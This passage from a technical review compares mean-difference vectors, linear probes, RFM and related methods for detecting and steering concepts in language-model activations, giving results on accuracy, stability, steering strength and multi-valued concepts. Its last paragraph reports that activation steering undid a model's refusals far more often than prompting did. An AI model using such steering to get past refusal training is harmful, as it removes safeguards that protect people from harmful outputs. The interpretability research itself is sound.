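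The lead over xRFM on CounterFact depends on how the data is split. Several statements in that dataset share a subject, so the same subject can appear in both the training and test sets. When *RAPTOR* puts all statements about a subject in the same set, the lead falls from 1.9 points to 0.01. This check does not test the mean difference method.

None of these results show whether the gap between the mean difference and a trained probe widens with more examples, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found in image networks. *RAPTOR* varies the number of training texts, but only for its own probe. Its mathematical analysis assumes Gaussian activations and labels generated along one true direction. Under these assumptions, for a given penalty and signal strength, the probe's accuracy and its cosine with that direction depend only on the ratio of examples to dimensions, *n*/*d*. On real activations,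 accuracies predicted with the help of this theory had a median rank correlation of 0.86 with measured accuracies across sample sizes. This figure is somewhat optimistic because each correlation uses the penalty that made it highest.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) found a larger difference between linear probes and RFM vectors. For each of three topics, the study used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles, in which experts had labelled the topic as present or absent. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first three methods, this is an average over four language models.

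| Topic | Model's own yes-or-no answer | First RFM vector | Linear probe | Word counts | Best fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 90.8 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 95.7 |
| Social | 81.8 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 86.5 | 93.4 |
| Governance | 80.5 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 89.7 |

The linear probe beat the RFM vectors with every model and topic. Averaging the scores of the five leading eigenvectors made the RFM results worse on all three topics. But on governance, the probe was only half a point better than a classifier that counts words and short phrases and needs no language model.

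The two methods differ in more than the direction. The probe fits a ridge classifier at each layer and then learns how to combine the layers' scores, whereas the RFM score gives every layer equal weight. In the table, the probe was also trained on 1,600 sentences and the RFM on 1,000. Hazenoot and colleagues report that the probe still did better when both methods used the same sentences. They also report that it did better in 20 of 21 comparisons on governance where both methods used the same sentences and the same prompt. Learning the layer weights could still explain much of the probe's advantage.

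In *RAPTOR*, xRFM matched the linear probe, apparently because it classified texts with its nonlinear predictor. Hazenoot and colleagues instead used only the eigenvectors. Reducing the predictor to one direction may lose much of what it learned, so the predictor's accuracy does not reliably indicate the quality of the vector.

Hsu and colleagues also tested how well directions detect concepts, using 11 tasks such as distinguishing requests for C++ code from requests for Python. They scored each text along one direction and fitted a classifier to that score. Averaged over layers, RFM directions reached 93% to 97% and random directions 66% to 68%. At the best layer, random directions reached 87% to 95%, so the contrasting prompts must have differed in many ways besides the concept. They also tested directions from fine-tuning methods, which did little better than random ones, but not mean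 differences or logistic probes.

### Stability and computing time

To measure stability, *RAPTOR* drops a random 20% of the texts and recomputes the vector, repeats this 20 times, and takes the average absolute cosine between the resulting vectors. The table gives the median over 18 combinations of model and dataset, after averaging over layers. Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS) estimates a distribution over directions instead of a single direction.

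| Method | Stability | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 82.7% |
| GCS | 0.95 | 84.9% |
| RAPTOR | 0.90 | 86.6% |
| Untuned logistic | 0.81 | 83.6% |
| xRFM | 0.70 | 86.4% |

The mean difference is again the most stable method, as it was on BERT and on image networks. These numbers look much higher than the earlier ones partly because any two runs share most of their texts. Let ρ be the sampling error of the mean difference from all the texts, as a fraction of the squared distance between the true averages. If the error spreads over many dimensions, the expected cosine in this test is

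$$\frac{1 + \rho}{1 + 1.25\rho}.$$

This value never falls below 0.80, even if the labels are meaningless. A value of 0.99 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.96 between vectors from entirely new texts. On CounterFact, two of the three models score 0.93, which corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.70. RAPTOR's 0.90 would also be lower for vectors from new texts, but no simple formula gives the amount. The value for xRFM comes from scaled activations, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

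*RAPTOR* plots training times measured with one CPU worker per fit. The mean difference and the untuned probe are the fastest, RAPTOR is slower, and GCS and xRFM are much slower still. RAPTOR's procedure needs 101 fits per layer, or 8,080 for one concept at all 80 layers of Llama-3.1-70B. Someone who needs a detector at only one layer can easily run the 101 fits, and gains about four points of accuracy over the mean difference.

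### Steering with a fixed or an adaptive strength

For steering, the mean difference does about as well as a trained probe. Hsu and colleagues steered four models towards 11 behaviours that the prompt didn't ask for, such as reasoning step by step or writing in C++. They computed most directions from 200 labelled prompts. One version used a single strength α for the whole text, chosen by trying a range of values and scoring the results. In the other, the strength depends on the current activations:

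$$\alpha = c \cdot h + c_0.$$

They learned *c* and $c_0$ at each layer from ten prompts paired with suitable answers. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Strength and vector | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, mean difference | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| Fixed, logistic | 55.1 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Fixed, RFM | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
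| Fixed, random | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Adaptive, mean difference | 58.6 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 |
| Adaptive, logistic | 58.9 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Adaptive, RFM | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Adaptive, random | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

With either a fixed or an adaptive strength, the mean difference beats the logistic probe on two models and loses on the other two. Each success rate comes from 550 test prompts, so differences of about two points could easily be due to chance. The mean difference loses most clearly on the smallest model with a fixed strength, where it trails by more than eight points. RFM directions have a small advantage, but only with adaptive strengths.

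The steering strength matters more than the direction. Making the strength adaptive improves steering with the mean-difference direction by almost 10 points on average, while the three computed directions differ by less than 2 points on average at a fixed strength. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with an adaptive strength does better than any computed direction with a fixed strength. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept, because much of the control can come from the learned strengths.

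Choosing the strength also takes most of the time. Searching for a fixed strength took between 36 minutes and 2.9 hours per task, depending on the model. Learning the adaptive strengths took between 68 and 218 seconds, which was 20 to 49 times as fast. Replacing a trained probe with a mean difference would save very little time in either case.

*RAPTOR* sets the strength with a formula instead. It finds the smallest step that makes the probe 99.99% certain of the concept:

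$$\alpha = \frac{9.21 - g(h)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Here *g(h)* is the probe's score before steering, and 9.21 is the score for a probability of 99.99%. Steering always reaches this target, but only because the formula solves for it. In one published example, steering towards hate speech instead produced a sentence praising diverse perspectives.

In a separate test, a language model rated how well steered film reviews expressed the intended sentiment, from 1 to 10. The average was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS and 2.88 with RAPTOR, so the effect was small. The averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced a valid text. The test didn't include the mean difference.

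### Concepts with many values

A concept such as "animal" covers many different things, and one direction may not be enough to represent them all. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It extends AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tests steering with simpler concepts. AxBench rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. MAxBench adds a fourth rating for diversity, so a method that makes the model write only about cats scores lower than one that produces many kinds of animal.

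Most of the methods describe the concept as a flat region of activation space with several dimensions. To steer, the benchmark draws a random point from the region,

$$p = Lz + b,$$

where the columns of *L* are the region's directions, *z* is a list of random numbers centred on zero, and *b* is the centre. It then replaces *h* with a mixture of *h* and *p*.

The mean difference extends naturally to this setting. One computes the average activations for each value, such as each day of the week, and takes the differences between all pairs of averages. Seven days give 21 differences, but these span at most six dimensions, because all of them can be built from the six differences between one day and the others. A singular value decomposition then finds the leading directions. The centre *b* is the average over all the concept's examples, so this method still needs no trained classifier.

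The table shows Gemma-3-1B's MAxBench score averaged over the six concepts, and the scores for days of the week on all four models.

| Method | All concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mean difference | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise mean differences | 1.59 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
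| Linear probe, several directions | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

With several dimensions, the mean differences score about as well as the probe, always within 0.05. A trained classifier is therefore unnecessary for concepts with many values, at least for steering.

The single mean difference scores much lower, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Since *z* is as often negative as positive, half of the method's samples push the text away from the concept if the benchmark samples single directions by the same formula. Because the centre *b* is zero, the mixture also pulls the activations towards the origin instead of typical values, which may explain why fluency falls to 1.33, compared with 1.87 for pairwise mean differences. Appapogu and colleagues note that adding a vector to the activations is the more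 common way to steer with a single direction. They chose the mixture because addition often made the model repeat a few examples of the concept.

Much of the benefit comes from the centre, which is the average of the concept examples. On Gemma-3-1B, a baseline that picks random points around this average scores 1.39 without finding any directions. The baseline does much worse on the other three models, so the directions also matter there.

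For concepts with a natural order, a curve can do better than a flat region. Appapogu and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages for the seven days. It scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, the highest on that model, but 1.71 on Llama-3.1-8B, below the pairwise mean differences.

### Asking the model directly

Steering methods also compete with simply asking for the concept in the prompt, which requires no vector. Appapogu and colleagues report that AxBench found prompting works better than steering for simple concepts. In their own tests, no steering method consistently beats prompting for concepts with many values. Prompting does poorly on Gemma-3-1B but outperforms nearly every other method on the larger models.

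The per-task results of Hsu and colleagues are consistent with this. On Qwen2.5-7B, excluding one task that tries to undo the model's refusals, prompting succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 86.3% for RFM directions with an adaptive strength and 64.0% with a fixed one. On the refusal task, prompting succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 88% for an adaptive strength and 76% for a fixed one, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests usually refuses a request to stop refusing.
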